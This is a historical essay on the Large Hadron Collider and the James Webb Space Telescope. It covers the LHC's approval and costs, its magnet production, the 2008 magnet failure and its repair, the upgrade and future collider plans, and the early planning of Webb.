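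Maiani was not entirely convinced by this argument, because the SSC could have raised its luminosity later, while the LHC could not easily raise its energy. But it kept most European physicists behind the LHC. Llewellyn Smith doubted that CERN could build the LHC if the SSC went ahead. In March 1992, when Llewellyn Smith was deciding whether to become a candidate to run CERN, Herwig Schopper, a former head of CERN, persuaded him that the SSC would probably fail.

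The SSC began with a budget of about $4.4 billion. Ge and Lu (2026), in *How much is too much?*, calculate that this was 0.09% of American GDP, while the LHC's cost at approval was 0.027% of the GDP of CERN's member states. Estimates of the SSC's cost later rose above $8 billion and then $11 billion. The House of Representatives voted to end the project in June 1992, but the Senate rescued it. Congress canceled it in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometers of tunnel.

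The SSC had other problems besides its rising cost. Llewellyn Smith thinks the Americans should have built it at Fermilab, an existing accelerator laboratory near Chicago, because in Texas they had to assemble a new team as well as construct new buildings. The Americans had also rebuffed Japanese physicists who wanted a joint project in 1984, then asked Japan for $2 billion after the design was settled. Riordan, who was writing a history of the SSC, believed Japan might have paid about $1 billion if the Clinton administration had made concessions on import quotas for auto parts.

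The cancellation at first made CERN's position harder, because several member states asked why they should pay for a proton collider if the Americans had given up on theirs. But the LHC now had no rival at the highest energies, and American physicists had lost their planned machine.

### Ten years to approval

Between 1984 and 1994 CERN was waiting both for governments to pay and for proof that its magnets would work.

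Governments were the first obstacle. CERN had started building LEP only in September 1983, and the British government announced an inquiry into whether to leave CERN while the Lausanne workshop was in session. Britain stayed but demanded lower costs. Schopper, then running CERN, felt he could not ask the member states to commit themselves to another large machine of unknown cost. By Llewellyn Smith's account, the CERN Council, made up of member states' delegates, did not declare the LHC the right machine for the laboratory until December 1991, and it wanted a complete proposal ready two years later.

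Rubbia had told the Council that the LHC would cost about 1.9 billion Swiss francs and could be running in 1997, in parallel with LEP. Brianti's estimate for the proposal, in May 1993, was about 2.8 billion. Llewellyn Smith, who was about to take over from Rubbia, thought governments would never accept that, so Evans redesigned much of the machine. He saved a couple of hundred million francs, partly by using ordinary magnets instead of superconducting ones in the lines that carry protons to the ring. CERN's planners also found arguments for adjusting the old figure for inflation, and presented the new cost of about 2.4 billion as not very different from it.

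An outside panel endorsed the design, and in June 1994 seventeen member states voted for the LHC. Their votes were not enough, because Germany and Britain had recently secured a change in the voting rules. A financial decision now needed a majority of states that together paid at least 70% of the budget, which allowed the two countries to block it together. They blocked the LHC and demanded more money from France and Switzerland, which they said got more than their share of CERN's spending.

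The magnets were still in development during these years. The first 11-meter prototype of the two-in-one design, built with Italy's nuclear physics institute and an Italian company, reached CERN at the end of 1994, just before the Council met again. Maiani guesses that Germany had resisted partly because Björn Wiik, who headed the German accelerator laboratory DESY, did not believe such magnets would work.

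Money therefore caused most of the last year's delay, since CERN already had a finished proposal and a favorable review. The earlier delay is harder to divide between money and technology. In 1990 CERN had no long two-in-one magnet to show governments, but willing governments could have paid for faster work on one. Earlier approval would not have freed the tunnel from LEP, either. For years CERN considered running LEP and the LHC side by side, but it abandoned the idea in 1995. Unless LEP had also closed earlier, approval in 1990 would probably have brought the LHC forward by less than four years.

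### The missing-magnet plan

Germany and Britain also wanted CERN to plan for 2% annual inflation but be compensated for only 1%, so that its budget would shrink by about 1% a year in real terms. The terms the Council agreed were harsher at first. Foà reports in *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* that contributions would not rise from 1995 to 1997 and would then rise by 1% a year. At 2% inflation, a country's payment in 2004 would be worth about 12% less than in 1994. France and Switzerland broke the deadlock by agreeing to a 2% annual adjustment to their own payments.

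To fit the LHC into this budget, Llewellyn Smith and Evans proposed leaving out a third of the dipoles, the magnets that bend the beam around the ring. Fewer dipoles mean a lower energy, because together they have to turn each proton through a full circle:

E ≈ 0.3 × B × L / 2π

Here E is the energy of each beam in GeV (thousandths of a TeV), B is the magnetic field in teslas and L is the combined length of the dipoles in meters. The LHC as built has 1,232 dipoles, each about 14.2 meters long. At 8.4 teslas they can hold a beam of about 7 TeV. Two-thirds of the dipoles could hold only 4.7 TeV at the same field. To reach the plan's first target of 5 TeV per beam, or 10 TeV per collision, that smaller number would have needed about 9 teslas, which Evans says was the highest field the dipoles had to withstand.

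In December 1994 the CERN Council approved building the LHC in two stages. The collider would start at 10 TeV in 2004, and CERN would add the remaining magnets to reach 14 TeV in 2008. If a review in 1997 found enough money from countries outside CERN, CERN could instead build the whole machine at once and reach 14 TeV in 2004.

Few people at CERN seem to have wanted the first version. Evans said that it "would have been a terrible thing to do", and CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* calls the two-stage option largely impractical. Maiani recalls doubts that the complicated cooling system could work with a third of the magnets missing. He still considers the proposal brilliant, because it got governments to commit and gave CERN time to find the rest of the money.

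### One stage after all

Japan was the first to offer money, in June 1995. It contributed 300 million francs in total, by Maiani's figures, and Japanese companies received orders for some of the superconducting cable. India and Russia followed in 1996, and Canada that December.

The American money came indirectly from the SSC. A panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell found that the government's spending plans for particle physics still included a temporary increase planned for the SSC, and recommended using it to join the LHC. The United States agreed to contribute $500 million, about $200 million of it in equipment for the accelerator and the rest for detectors. Fermilab could build some of the LHC's focusing magnets with facilities intended for the SSC.

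But in June 1996 Germany announced that it would cut its payments to CERN by 8 to 9% because of the cost of reunification. Britain asked for the same reduction, and other countries insisted that any cut apply to everyone. Maiani estimated that CERN lost 600 or 700 million francs over the construction period, while Roger Cashmore, then its research director, estimated 900 million. The Americans objected that they had offered their money to improve the project, not to let member states pay less.

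The solution was to relax the limits on borrowing so that CERN could take out loans during construction and repay them from its budget after the machine was finished. In December 1996 the Council approved the full LHC in a single stage, together with the budget cut. The start moved to 2005, a year later than in the missing-magnet plan, but the machine would have its full set of magnets three years sooner. The Council acted before all of the outside money was certain, since the formal agreement with the United States came a year after the approval.

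This plan had no reserve. Looking back, Evans considered a financial crisis inevitable. Llewellyn Smith used to say that time was the LHC's reserve, meaning that CERN would cover extra costs by finishing later and using the additional years' budgets.

### Closing LEP

Contractors digging tunnels and caverns for the LHC were due to break into the LEP tunnel in early 2001. In the summer of 2000, one of LEP's experiments recorded three collisions that might have produced a Higgs boson with a mass of about 114 GeV, at the top of LEP's range. Physicists asked to run LEP for another year.

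Maiani's staff estimated that this would cost about 120 million francs, largely because CERN would have to pay the contractors while they waited. He judged that LEP would need four or five more years, not one, to turn the hint into a discovery. The Council would not provide extra money, and Maiani shut LEP down. When he learned in January 2001 that its main power lines were still connected, he threatened to go down and cut them himself. The hint faded with further analysis, and in 2012 the LHC found the Higgs at about 125 GeV, a mass beyond LEP's reach.

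### The 2001 overrun

In 1999 CERN asked companies for trial bids on a first batch of magnets, and the price was about twice what it had planned. Evans believed the companies were charging for risks they did not yet understand, so CERN rejected the bids and spent more on prototypes. The bids for the full set, which arrived in the summer of 2001, were lower but still 30% above the plan, and this time CERN had to accept. Maiani then asked every group for the full cost of finishing the project.

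In September he told the member states that the LHC would cost 850 million francs more than the 2.6 billion allotted to it. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) gives most of the breakdown:

| Source of the increase | Million Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Magnet assembly | 180 |
| Unplanned prototypes | 150 |
| Outside contractors | 150 |
| Computing | 120 |
| Cavern for the CMS detector | 70 |
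| Lower contributions from non-member states | 50 |
| CERN's larger share of the detectors | 50 |
| Smaller items | about 80 |

The cavern was expensive because workers hit an underground river and had to freeze the ground with liquid nitrogen before they could dig.

Only 480 million of the 850 million was for items in the original LHC budget, an overrun of about 18%. CERN had expected its general budget to absorb the rest. Maiani's team also added future research costs to its presentation, which pushed the total above a billion francs, and the Dutch delegate asked him to resign on the spot. Maiani later called this a clear mistake in communication.

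The Council appointed an external committee under Robert Aymar, a specialist in superconducting magnets who was leading the design of ITER, an international fusion reactor. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) reports that the committee blamed CERN's managers but praised the staff and found the LHC technically sound. Its 20 or so recommendations included closer checks of spending against progress and a reserve for unexpected costs. It also told CERN to count staff salaries in the cost of a job. Leaving them out makes work by CERN's own staff look cheaper than it is, which can lead managers to do in-house what a contractor could do for less.

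Managers deserve some of the blame. A German delegate complained that they had started new programs despite the tight budget, and Maiani admitted that CERN had not thoroughly reviewed its activities in response to the 1996 cut. But the cut was larger than the machine's own overrun of 480 million francs, and the governments that imposed it had also approved a plan without a reserve. The revised cost of about 3.1 billion francs was closer to Brianti's 1993 figure of 2.8 billion than to the 2.4 billion that CERN had presented, although inflation and design changes make this a rough comparison.

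### How the date moved

In December 2001 Maiani still said a delay to ease the finances would be unacceptable. A few weeks later, a review of the suppliers concluded that the superconducting cable would not be complete before the end of 2005. CERN moved the start from 2005 to mid-2007.

The cable gave CERN a technical reason for a delay it also needed for financial reasons. Two more years of CERN's regular budget would cover roughly half the extra cost without increasing contributions. Maiani had been considering this since the autumn. Cuts elsewhere paid for much of the rest. CERN stopped most research on future accelerators and planned to shut its older machines for a year in 2005, which freed engineers and technicians for the LHC.

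Even then, the bills for cables and magnets would come faster than CERN could pay them from its annual budget. Commercial banks offered only expensive loans, so in December 2002 CERN borrowed 300 million euros from the European Investment Bank at 4%. Stretching out the payments solved the money problem, but it meant that the LHC could not have started sooner even if the manufacturers had caught up.

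### What the LHC cost

CERN's accounts from 2009, which Maiani and Bonolis reproduce, put the total cost to the laboratory at about 6.5 billion francs:

| Item | Personnel | Materials | Total (million Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and experimental areas | 1,150 | 3,685 | 4,835 |
| Upgrades to the accelerators that feed the ring | 86 | 67 | 153 |
| Detectors, construction and research | 879 | 312 | 1,191 |
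| Detectors, testing and preparation | – | 181 | 181 |
| Computing | 86 | 93 | 179 |
| Total | 2,202 | 4,337 | 6,539 |

A third of this is staff costs, which the 2.6 billion francs allotted in 1996 did not include. The figure for machine and experimental areas is close to the 4.6 billion that CERN's staff bulletin gives for the LHC.

Even the 6.5 billion covers only what CERN spent. It excludes equipment that other countries supplied for the accelerator and most of what universities and national laboratories paid toward the detectors. It also excludes the original tunnel, which CERN had already paid for as part of LEP, so a laboratory without such a tunnel would have had to spend more to build the LHC.

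### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now wants to take the same approach with the Future Circular Collider, starting with an electron–positron machine. It estimates that this machine would cost 15 billion francs, including the tunnel and four detectors. In May 2026 the CERN Council unanimously adopted a strategy that names the machine as the preferred successor to the LHC, and the Council aims to decide in 2028 whether to build it, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026).

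Most of the money for the LHC's proposed successor would come from CERN's existing budget, as it did for the LHC. According to Scientific American, Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the laboratory until the end of 2025, said this could cover 65% of the construction cost, which leaves a gap of more than 5 billion francs. *Regrouping for success* (Fountas, 2026) lists 860 million euros in pledges from private donors and 3 billion euros in a draft European Union budget. Together these would fill about two-thirds of the gap, but the EU money is not yet secure. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (October 2026) described the funding talks ahead as difficult. If the full machine proves unaffordable, the strategy's fallback is a reduced version of the same collider.

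The feasibility study describes the design as technically ready for construction, but work would not begin until the early 2030s under the timeline in CERN's *Future Circular Collider*. Installation would run from 2038 to 2046, and the collider would start in the late 2040s, about 20 years after the Council's decision.

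## The Large Hadron Collider: making the magnets, installing them and repairing the 2008 failure

The CERN Council had approved the full LHC by the end of 1996, but engineers made their last major change to the dipoles, the magnets that bend the beam, only in 1999. Lucio Rossi, who oversaw the dipoles' production, writes in *The longest journey* (2006) that CERN needed about 10 years of research, models and prototypes before it could invite bids for the first large order. Refining the models, preparing the factories and building the first 90 dipoles took another five years. The factories then reached full speed and made the remaining 90% in three years.

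### Why the dipoles were hard to make

The LEP tunnel fixed the ring's size, so beams of 7 TeV required a field of 8.33 teslas in all 1,232 dipoles. A ring twice as large would have needed only half the field. To produce 8.33 teslas, each dipole needs a current of nearly 12,000 amperes in its coils, which are made of niobium-titanium, a superconductor that carries current without resistance when cold enough. Niobium-titanium tolerates stronger fields at lower temperatures, so in 1989 CERN decided to cool the magnets with superfluid helium to 1.9 kelvin above absolute zero, which gave them a sufficient margin above 8 teslas.

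The temperature margin is small, and a slight movement of the winding can produce enough friction to warm a spot above the limit. That spot stops superconducting and heats up, which engineers call a quench. A dipole at full field stores about 7 megajoules, enough to destroy the coil if it all turns to heat in one place. When a quench starts, heaters warm the rest of the coil within 50 milliseconds to spread the energy out.

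The dipoles also had to be nearly identical. Rossi's *Experience with LHC magnets from prototyping to large-scale industrial production and integration* explains that their bending strengths could differ by only a few parts in 10,000, and that the weakest dipole would limit the energy of the whole machine. Coil sizes could differ by at most 100 micrometers, because an error that large changes the main field by about 0.1%. Each finished assembly was 15 meters long and weighed about 28 tonnes. It had to curve by 9 millimeters to follow the beam, with its ends positioned to within about 0.3 millimeters.

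### What the prototypes taught

By 1993 short models of the dipole reached about 8 teslas at 4.3 kelvin, as expected. At 1.9 kelvin they fell short of the 10 teslas that CERN had promised, and they needed long training to get past 9. Training means quenching a magnet repeatedly so that its windings settle and it reaches a higher field. In slides on the history of the magnets, Bottura notes that the models still achieved 90 to 95% of what their cable could carry, and calls them "a badly sold success". Engineers could measure the cable's limit on short samples, but they had to build magnets to learn how close a winding would come to it.

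The first long prototypes, at 10 meters, also went well. By Rossi's account, the first three would have been good enough for the final machine, but CERN had changed the design before anyone tested them. One reason was disappointment with the short models, which Rossi attributes to unrealistic expectations. CERN also widened the opening for the beam from 50 to 56 millimeters, which forced other changes. To save money, it chose a narrower cable, which lowered the field, and lengthened the magnets from 9.2 to 14.3 meters to compensate.

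The longer magnets were harder to assemble, mainly because their curvature was difficult to control. Until 1993 CERN had left most prototype work to companies, partly because its shrinking staff was busy with LEP. It then set up a workshop for short models and another for assembling full-size magnets, so that its engineers could work out the procedures themselves.

The last major change was to the collars, the rigid clamps that hold the coils against the magnetic forces. For years CERN had preferred an aluminum alloy. In 1999 it switched to stainless steel, which cost more but left more room for small errors in manufacture and assembly.

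Rossi (2004), in *LHC dipole production begins to take off*, reports that more than two years passed between a decision to change the prototype and a test of the change at low temperature. At that pace, a 10-year program has room for at most five rounds in which each test informs the next design. Faster calculation would have shortened each round only a little, because most of the work was making and testing a magnet. It might have reduced the number of rounds, especially if it had pointed to steel collars from the start. The 10 years also included redesigns to save money and years when CERN had few people to spare, so the technology itself needed less than 10 years.

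CERN asked three companies to build 30 dipole magnets each and planned to invite bids for the main order once each company had finished 10. But it invited the bids in spring 2001, when the companies had completed only a few magnets between them and just one was getting good results. The prices in those bids contributed to the 2001 cost overrun.

The magnet design changed during production. Measurements of the first magnets showed small distortions in the field, so engineers reshaped the copper wedges inside the coils after 35 magnets and added a thin spacer after about 160.

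### Production in three factories

Under the main contracts, signed in spring 2002, a French consortium of Alstom and Jeumont, the Italian company Ansaldo and the German company Babcock Noell were each to build 386 dipoles. Workers wound the coils, clamped them in collars, fitted the iron yoke around them and welded on the steel shell that holds the helium.

CERN bought nearly all the main components itself and supplied them to the factories. This kept the components uniform and let CERN order those with the longest lead times before it had chosen the manufacturers, but it also made CERN liable for late deliveries. Over more than four years, its contractors moved 120,000 tonnes of material around Europe, with five international truckloads a day.

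Making the magnets in large quantities caused problems that had not appeared with the prototypes. The dipoles and other magnets needed 1,200 tonnes of cable, with superconducting filaments 6 to 7 micrometers thick inside copper wire. The wire kept breaking as manufacturers drew it out. Investigators first suspected the niobium-titanium that CERN had supplied, but the main cause was metal chips that got into the wire at every stage of production, so the factories needed to clean more thoroughly. Rossi, in *LHC meets industry*, describes a similar change of approach in coating the wires. CERN had expected to hand over specifications and receive finished parts, but the companies could not meet the specifications until CERN also developed the manufacturing process.

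Babcock Noell studied its whole production line with the University of Hanover and identified coil winding as the bottleneck. It hired 30 to 40% more people than the other two firms and delivered 3.5 to 4 dipoles a week, when its contract required 3 to 3.3. It finished seven months early. Rossi doubts that all three firms could have worked at that pace, because CERN would have run short of components.

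Defects were common at the start, as CERN had expected, and then became rare. A second series of defective coils appeared when production was almost stable. The factories had hired many new workers, and the experienced technicians who had built the prototypes were now supervising instead of winding. Some procedures left too little margin for beginners' small mistakes.

Inspectors caught many defects by running a current of only 8 amperes through the coils at room temperature and measuring the magnetic field, which a misplaced part distorts in a recognizable way. CERN usually approved good coils within two hours. By mid-2004 it had held back 13 coils, and engineers found a manufacturing mistake in 11 of them. Without this check, a mistake might have gone unnoticed until the cold test, about 10 months after a coil was made. At the 2004 delivery rate, the factories would have produced more than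 300 magnets in that time.

CERN saved at least two years by ordering most of the major tooling early, under a plan dating from 1998, before it had settled the assembly procedure or awarded the main contracts. It therefore risked buying equipment that would not suit the final magnet, especially the large welding presses. Any project can save time by overlapping phases in this way if its managers have the money and are willing to risk wasting some of it. In October 2006 Rossi expected the last dipoles that month, in line with the schedule fixed in 2001.

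### How quickly the factories learned

Fessia, Regis and Rossi (2007), in *Industrial Learning Curves*, measured how much faster the work became with practice. They used the production records of 1,125 sets of collared coils and 1,090 completed magnet assemblies from the three firms, and removed the time during which a unit sat idle in the workshop. They then fitted the hours spent on each unit to a standard model:

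T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(n) is the number of hours the nth unit takes, and b describes how quickly the hours fall. Engineers usually quote the learning percentage, p = 2^(−b), which is the fraction of the hours that remains each time the number of units doubles. A lower percentage means faster learning. Fessia and colleagues found that the dipoles typically had a learning percentage between 80 and 85%, compared with 85% for the magnets of RHIC, an American collider.

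The 32nd unit comes after five doublings, so at these rates it takes between 0.80⁵ and 0.85⁵ of the original time, or 33 to 44%. If the first magnet took 1,000 hours, the 32nd would take 330 to 440. Each firm built about 416, and by the same formula the last would take 140 to 240 hours. The time per magnet would therefore fall by more than half by the 32nd, but by only about another 200 hours over the next 384. Fessia and colleagues likewise found that most of the learning was in place after 30 to 40 units. The first order of 30 per firm covered this period, so the companies could use it to find out what a magnet would really cost them.

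A single firm building all the dipoles would have moved further along the learning curve, but it would have had only one production line unless it expanded, and CERN would have lost the competition that kept prices down. Fessia and colleagues consider three suppliers a good choice for both speed and cost.

The cost of the collared coils fell more slowly than that of the later assembly work, with learning percentages about 10 points higher, probably because of the testing they required. Workers had to check the electrical properties and dimensions of the cured coil layers, each assembled pole and the finished collared coils, and then measure the magnetic field. Fessia and colleagues say that these steps could not be shortened without harming quality. As workers got faster at everything else, the tests would have taken up a growing share of the time.

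The factories could still have produced more. CERN's tooling would have supported five or six assemblies a week at each firm. For coils, two firms had their lowest costs at four a week, and the third, which had less winding equipment, at three. At four a week, a firm would take a little under two years to make 386 dipoles. With more winding equipment at the third firm and enough components at all three, the main production run might have been about a year shorter.

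### Installation and the cryogenic line

Before the magnets could go into the tunnel, contractors had to install the cryogenic line, a set of pipes that distributes cold helium around the ring. The line has eight sectors, each about 3.2 kilometers long. Installation of the first sector began in summer 2003 and ran into serious technical problems (Riddone 2006, *QRL installation and first experiences of operation*). The manufacturer had made some parts from a composite with short fibers instead of long ones, and these parts could not withstand impacts (Tavian 2007, *Cryogenic experience from CERN LHC*). Parts equivalent to two whole sectors needed repair.

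CERN took over the first sector, cut out what was already in the tunnel, repaired it and put it back. Coly and Kos's *Summary of QRL 7-8 repair and re-installation leak test results* lists the faults that leak tests revealed during this work, including bad welds and accidentally drilled holes. The contractor, Air Liquide, started on the other seven sectors at the end of 2004 with much more detailed procedures. According to CERN's *End of the line to build a circle*, it finished them 10 months later than the contract required.

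Hundreds of completed magnets meanwhile stood in CERN's car parks. Evans, the project leader, remembered seeing "a sea of blue dipoles" whenever he took a plane. The late cryogenic line probably delayed the project by less than 10 months, because the factories were still delivering dipoles in the autumn of 2006. Crews lowered the last dipole on April 26, 2007, and could have done so only a few months earlier even if the line had been on time.

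A month before that, on March 27, a support snapped when engineers put one of the assemblies that focus the beams under a pressure of 20 atmospheres. Scientific American's *Particle Collider Magnet Failure Blamed on Faulty Engineering* reports that Fermilab, which had designed and built the magnets, had missed something "extraordinarily simple" about the direction of the forces on them. Careful design could have avoided the mistake, but it wasn't found until the test.

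Engineers also had to repair about 3,500 connecting modules that did not expand properly when a sector warmed up. They sent a ping-pong ball with a radio transmitter through the beam pipe to check for blockages.

### The failure of September 19, 2008

On September 10, 2008, operators got both beams around the ring within hours. Evans recalled that the same step had taken two months at LEP. Engineers had tested seven of the LHC's eight sectors at high current but had not had time to test the last. When a faulty transformer interrupted work with the beams, they used the pause to test the remaining sector.

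The failure began in a joint between two magnets. At each of about 10,000 such joints, technicians had soldered together the superconducting cables that carry current from one magnet to the next. Solder has some resistance, so CERN allowed up to 0.6 billionths of an ohm per joint, and samples averaged 0.2. CERN Courier's *The subtle side of superconductivity* (2010) puts the resistance of the joint that failed at about 220 billionths.

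The heat produced in a joint is the square of the current times the resistance. At 7,000 amperes, which the sector had reached on September 18, this gives

7,000² × 220 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 11 watts

Investigators later worked out about the same figure from the temperature records. These showed a rise of 0.04 degrees near the joint that day, which nobody had noticed in time.

On September 19 the current reached 8,700 amperes, and the heat in the joint rose to about 17 watts. The accident then unfolded in the following way:

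1. The cable at the joint became warm enough to lose its superconductivity. Its resistance rose, which produced more heat, which raised the resistance further.
2. The current should have moved into the copper around the cable while the circuit discharged. This takes minutes, because the current falls by only 63% in the first 104 seconds. But the copper at the joint had a gap and was not in proper contact with the cable, so the cable melted.
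3. The protection system reacted only when the voltage across the circuit reached 1 volt. By then the joint was giving off nearly 9 kilowatts.
4. Within a second, an electric arc formed and burned through the vessel that held the liquid helium.
5. The helium expanded into the vacuum that insulates the magnets. It could not escape quickly enough through the relief ports, and the pressure pushed magnets off their supports and cracked the tunnel floor.

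The damage extended for about 750 meters, and soot and shreds of insulation contaminated the beam pipes well beyond that. Crews removed 53 magnets, 39 of them dipoles. They refurbished 16, replaced the other 37, and lowered the last magnet into the tunnel on April 30, 2009, according to CERN's timeline. They also cleaned 4 kilometers of beam pipe. Myers's *Seeking the Higgs boson* describes the changes meant to prevent a repetition. Half of the dipoles got more and larger relief ports, and 50 focusing magnets got stronger anchors. A new protection system monitors the joints between magnets and reacts at 0.3 millivolts, less than 1/3,000 of the old threshold.

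Beams returned in November 2009, 14 months after the accident. The Independent's *Hadron Collider to be closed amid fears of a very big bang* puts the repair cost at £25 million, small compared with the cost of the machine. Evans thinks the delay helped the experiments, because physicists used the time to calibrate their detectors with cosmic rays and could work faster once collisions began.

The LHC still could not run at full energy. In 2009 engineers found that the copper was badly connected at many other joints, with about 15% of the connections having five or six times the resistance they should have had. These joints were safe as long as the cables stayed superconducting, but a quench nearby could have destroyed one. CERN therefore limited each beam to 3.5 TeV, half the design energy. The research program began on March 30, 2010, 26 years after the Lausanne workshop.

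CERN raised the energy to 4 TeV per beam in 2012, and that July the two largest experiments announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. The machine had achieved its main aim at little more than half its intended energy. In February 2013 CERN shut it down for about two years to redo all 10,170 joints. It chose to restart at 6.5 TeV instead of 7 because of the training the magnets would need at higher currents. In 2006, when most of the magnets had been tested individually, Rossi had expected dipole quenches to take up only 10 to 15 days of commissioning.

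### Could CERN have prevented it?

*Difetti di progetto hanno causato l'incidente all'LHC* (Cappellini, 2010) reprinted a Nature article in which Rossi blamed the 2008 failure on poor design, lax quality control and a lack of diagnostics. The silver–tin solder melted only at a high temperature and did not flow easily into the joints. Technicians then used the same solder to attach the copper, and reheating the joint could ruin the connection they had just made. A second solder with a lower melting point would have avoided this. Evans replied that CERN had considered such a solder but rejected it because it contained lead, which would have endangered the workers.

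Jim Strait of Fermilab agreed with Rossi. He thought the designers had made the joints easy to install at the expense of robustness, and said such details "get short shrift because they are boring". CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008) did not mention design errors. But Physics Today's *LHC repair plan points to weaknesses in original design* (2009) noted that the list of repairs implied several, including one that some physicists thought CERN could not completely eliminate.

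Myers, who directed the repairs, put more weight on human error. Smoke from welding and other causes repeatedly set off alarms during installation, and technicians had to leave the tunnel each time. Myers suspects that a team skipped a joint after returning from one of these evacuations. Four people had signed off on the joint. His account is compatible with Rossi's, since a robust design has to allow for the occasional missed joint among 10,000.

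CERN had in fact estimated the risk. Evans recalls a figure of 1 in 10,000 for each joint, which means that engineers should have expected about one failure in the whole ring. If the joints fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Given these odds, it would have been worth fitting larger relief ports before the collider started. They would have limited the damage, though they would not have prevented the joint from failing.

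CERN could also have found the bad joint before the accident. Temperature sensors already in the tunnel registered it a day earlier, and a search of their data would have revealed it if anyone had known to look. Myers says that electronics were not advanced enough for the new protection system when CERN designed the LHC, but better checking would probably have prevented the accident without any new technology. An AI that could examine every routine component as closely as the magnets might well have saved CERN those 14 months, though it would have had less influence over whether a technician soldered a particular joint.

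### The High-Luminosity upgrade

CERN is now rebuilding part of the LHC to raise its luminosity to as much as 10 times the original design. The upgrade, called the High-Luminosity LHC, needs stronger magnets to squeeze the beams just before they collide. Their coils are made of niobium-tin, which remains superconducting in stronger fields than niobium-titanium but is brittle. The new focusing magnets have a wider opening for the beam and a peak field of 11.3 teslas, compared with 8.6 for the old ones.

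American laboratories began a program to develop these magnets in 2003, starting with models only 30 centimeters long. Williams's *The Final Magnet for the High-Luminosity Upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider* describes the failures that occurred before the magnets reached their final length of about 4.5 meters. In the second prototype, an aluminum shell broke at a sharp corner after a heat treatment had made the metal prone to tiny cracks. Four later magnets failed their acceptance tests because their coils were slightly too small at the ends, where a difference of 50 micrometers mattered. The coils moved when the current rose above 16,000 amperes, and the friction made them quench. Scans showed broken strands inside the cable, and the team solved the problem by compressing the coils more tightly.

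CERN built a longer version, at 7.2 meters, and had similar difficulties. Its short models worked, but the first long magnets underperformed, and engineers had to gradually improve how they made the coils and assembled the magnets. Despite decades of experience with the LHC's dipoles, they had to build full-length magnets to find these faults. In October 2026, after more than three decades of research on niobium-tin, CERN announced that all eight of its magnets and two spares were ready. Seven of the 10 American assemblies had also arrived.

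CERN switched off the LHC on June 29, 2026, and crews are to dismantle 1.2 kilometers of it to make room for equipment for the upgrade. Conover (2026), in *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*, gives 2030 as the planned start of the upgraded machine. During the shutdown that began in 2013, Myers expected CERN to replace the focusing magnets around 2022.

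## The James Webb Space Telescope: new technology, short budgets and testing errors

NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope (Webb) on December 25, 2021, and released its first scientific images on July 12, 2022. Astronomers and engineers had agreed on the kind of telescope they wanted at a workshop in September 1989, so the lead time from the workshop to the first images was almost 33 years. NASA first committed to a launch date in 2008, choosing June 2014. It missed that date by seven and a half years, and the cost nearly doubled.

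### What made Webb new

Webb observes mostly infrared light, because the expansion of the universe stretches the visible and ultraviolet light of the earliest galaxies to infrared wavelengths before it reaches us. The telescope has to be very cold, since warm objects give off infrared light of their own. The wavelength at which an object glows most strongly is roughly

λ = 2,900 / T

where λ is in micrometers and T is the temperature in kelvin. A mirror at room temperature (290 kelvin) glows most strongly at 10 micrometers, well within Webb's range, and would swamp the light of a faint galaxy. At 50 kelvin the peak is at 58 micrometers, outside that range. Bely, Illingworth and colleagues (2025), in *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture*, calculate that optics this cold glow less than the dusty background of the solar system, even well into the mid-infrared.

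Webb's main mirror is 6.5 meters across, wider than the nose cone of the rocket that launched it, so engineers built it to fold, mounting 18 hexagonal segments on a frame with hinged sides. After the frame unfolded in space, the segments had to line up precisely enough to act as a single surface. The telescope team's *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (2023) describes how operators worked out each segment's position from images and then adjusted it by remote control.

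A sunshield the size of a tennis court, made of five layers of thin film, keeps the mirror and instruments in permanent shade. The telescope behind it cools by radiating its heat into space. One instrument has a detector that must be kept even colder, at 6.7 kelvin, which required a new kind of refrigerator. Cold telescopes had flown before, but Illingworth (2011) told Congress in *The Next Great Observatory* that none had been as large or had such precise optics.

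Webb also had to work without repairs. Astronauts corrected Hubble's faulty optics in 1993, but Webb is about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth, four times as far as the moon, and no crew could reach it.

### From first idea to contractor, 1985 to 2002

In 1985, before Hubble had flown, Riccardo Giacconi decided it was time to plan its successor. He headed the institute in Baltimore that runs Hubble's scientific work. Space observatories typically took 10 to 15 years to complete, and Hubble was going to take more than 20. Giacconi wanted a mirror about 10 meters across, to stay ahead of the large ground-based telescopes then being planned.

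Pierre Bely, the institute's chief engineer, and the optics expert François Roddier presented a concept nine months later. Their telescope would have a one-piece mirror and orbit Earth, where exposure to deep space would cool it to about 150 kelvin. A Soviet Energia rocket with an enlarged nose cone would launch it fully assembled. Webb's designers kept the cooling method but changed the mirror, orbit and rocket.

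At the 1989 workshop, 130 people from universities, industry and government discussed the project for three days. According to Bely and colleagues, they agreed that the telescope should detect very faint objects in the mid-infrared, so it would have to be much colder than Bely and Roddier had proposed. They also judged that a 10-meter telescope in space, or a 16-meter one on the moon, was within reach of existing technology, but Garth Illingworth, who had organized the workshop, said in his 2011 testimony that building such a telescope became possible only in the late 1990s.

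The moon was under discussion because President George H. W. Bush had announced a return there that July. Engineers soon found that it was a poor site, because the surface reaches 400 kelvin by day, which would make observing impossible, and at night is still warmer than a shaded telescope in space. Astronauts would also have to prepare the ground and help install the telescope. NASA gave up its lunar plans, including the telescope, in 1992.

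The project became more definite in 1996, when a committee of astronomers recommended an infrared space telescope of at least 4 meters. In *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission*, Gardner, Mather and colleagues (2023) treat the committee's report as the start of the mission, which would make the lead time 26 years. Designers later chose an 8-meter segmented mirror, cooled to 50 kelvin by a sunshield, and then reduced its diameter to about 6.5 meters.

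In 2000, American astronomers ranked the telescope first among their proposed projects. In 2002, NASA chose TRW, now part of Northrop Grumman, as the main contractor and named the telescope after James Webb, who had run the agency during the Apollo program. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) gives early estimates of $1 billion to $3.5 billion, with launch between 2007 and 2011. These estimates were not yet commitments, and nobody had built most of the hardware.

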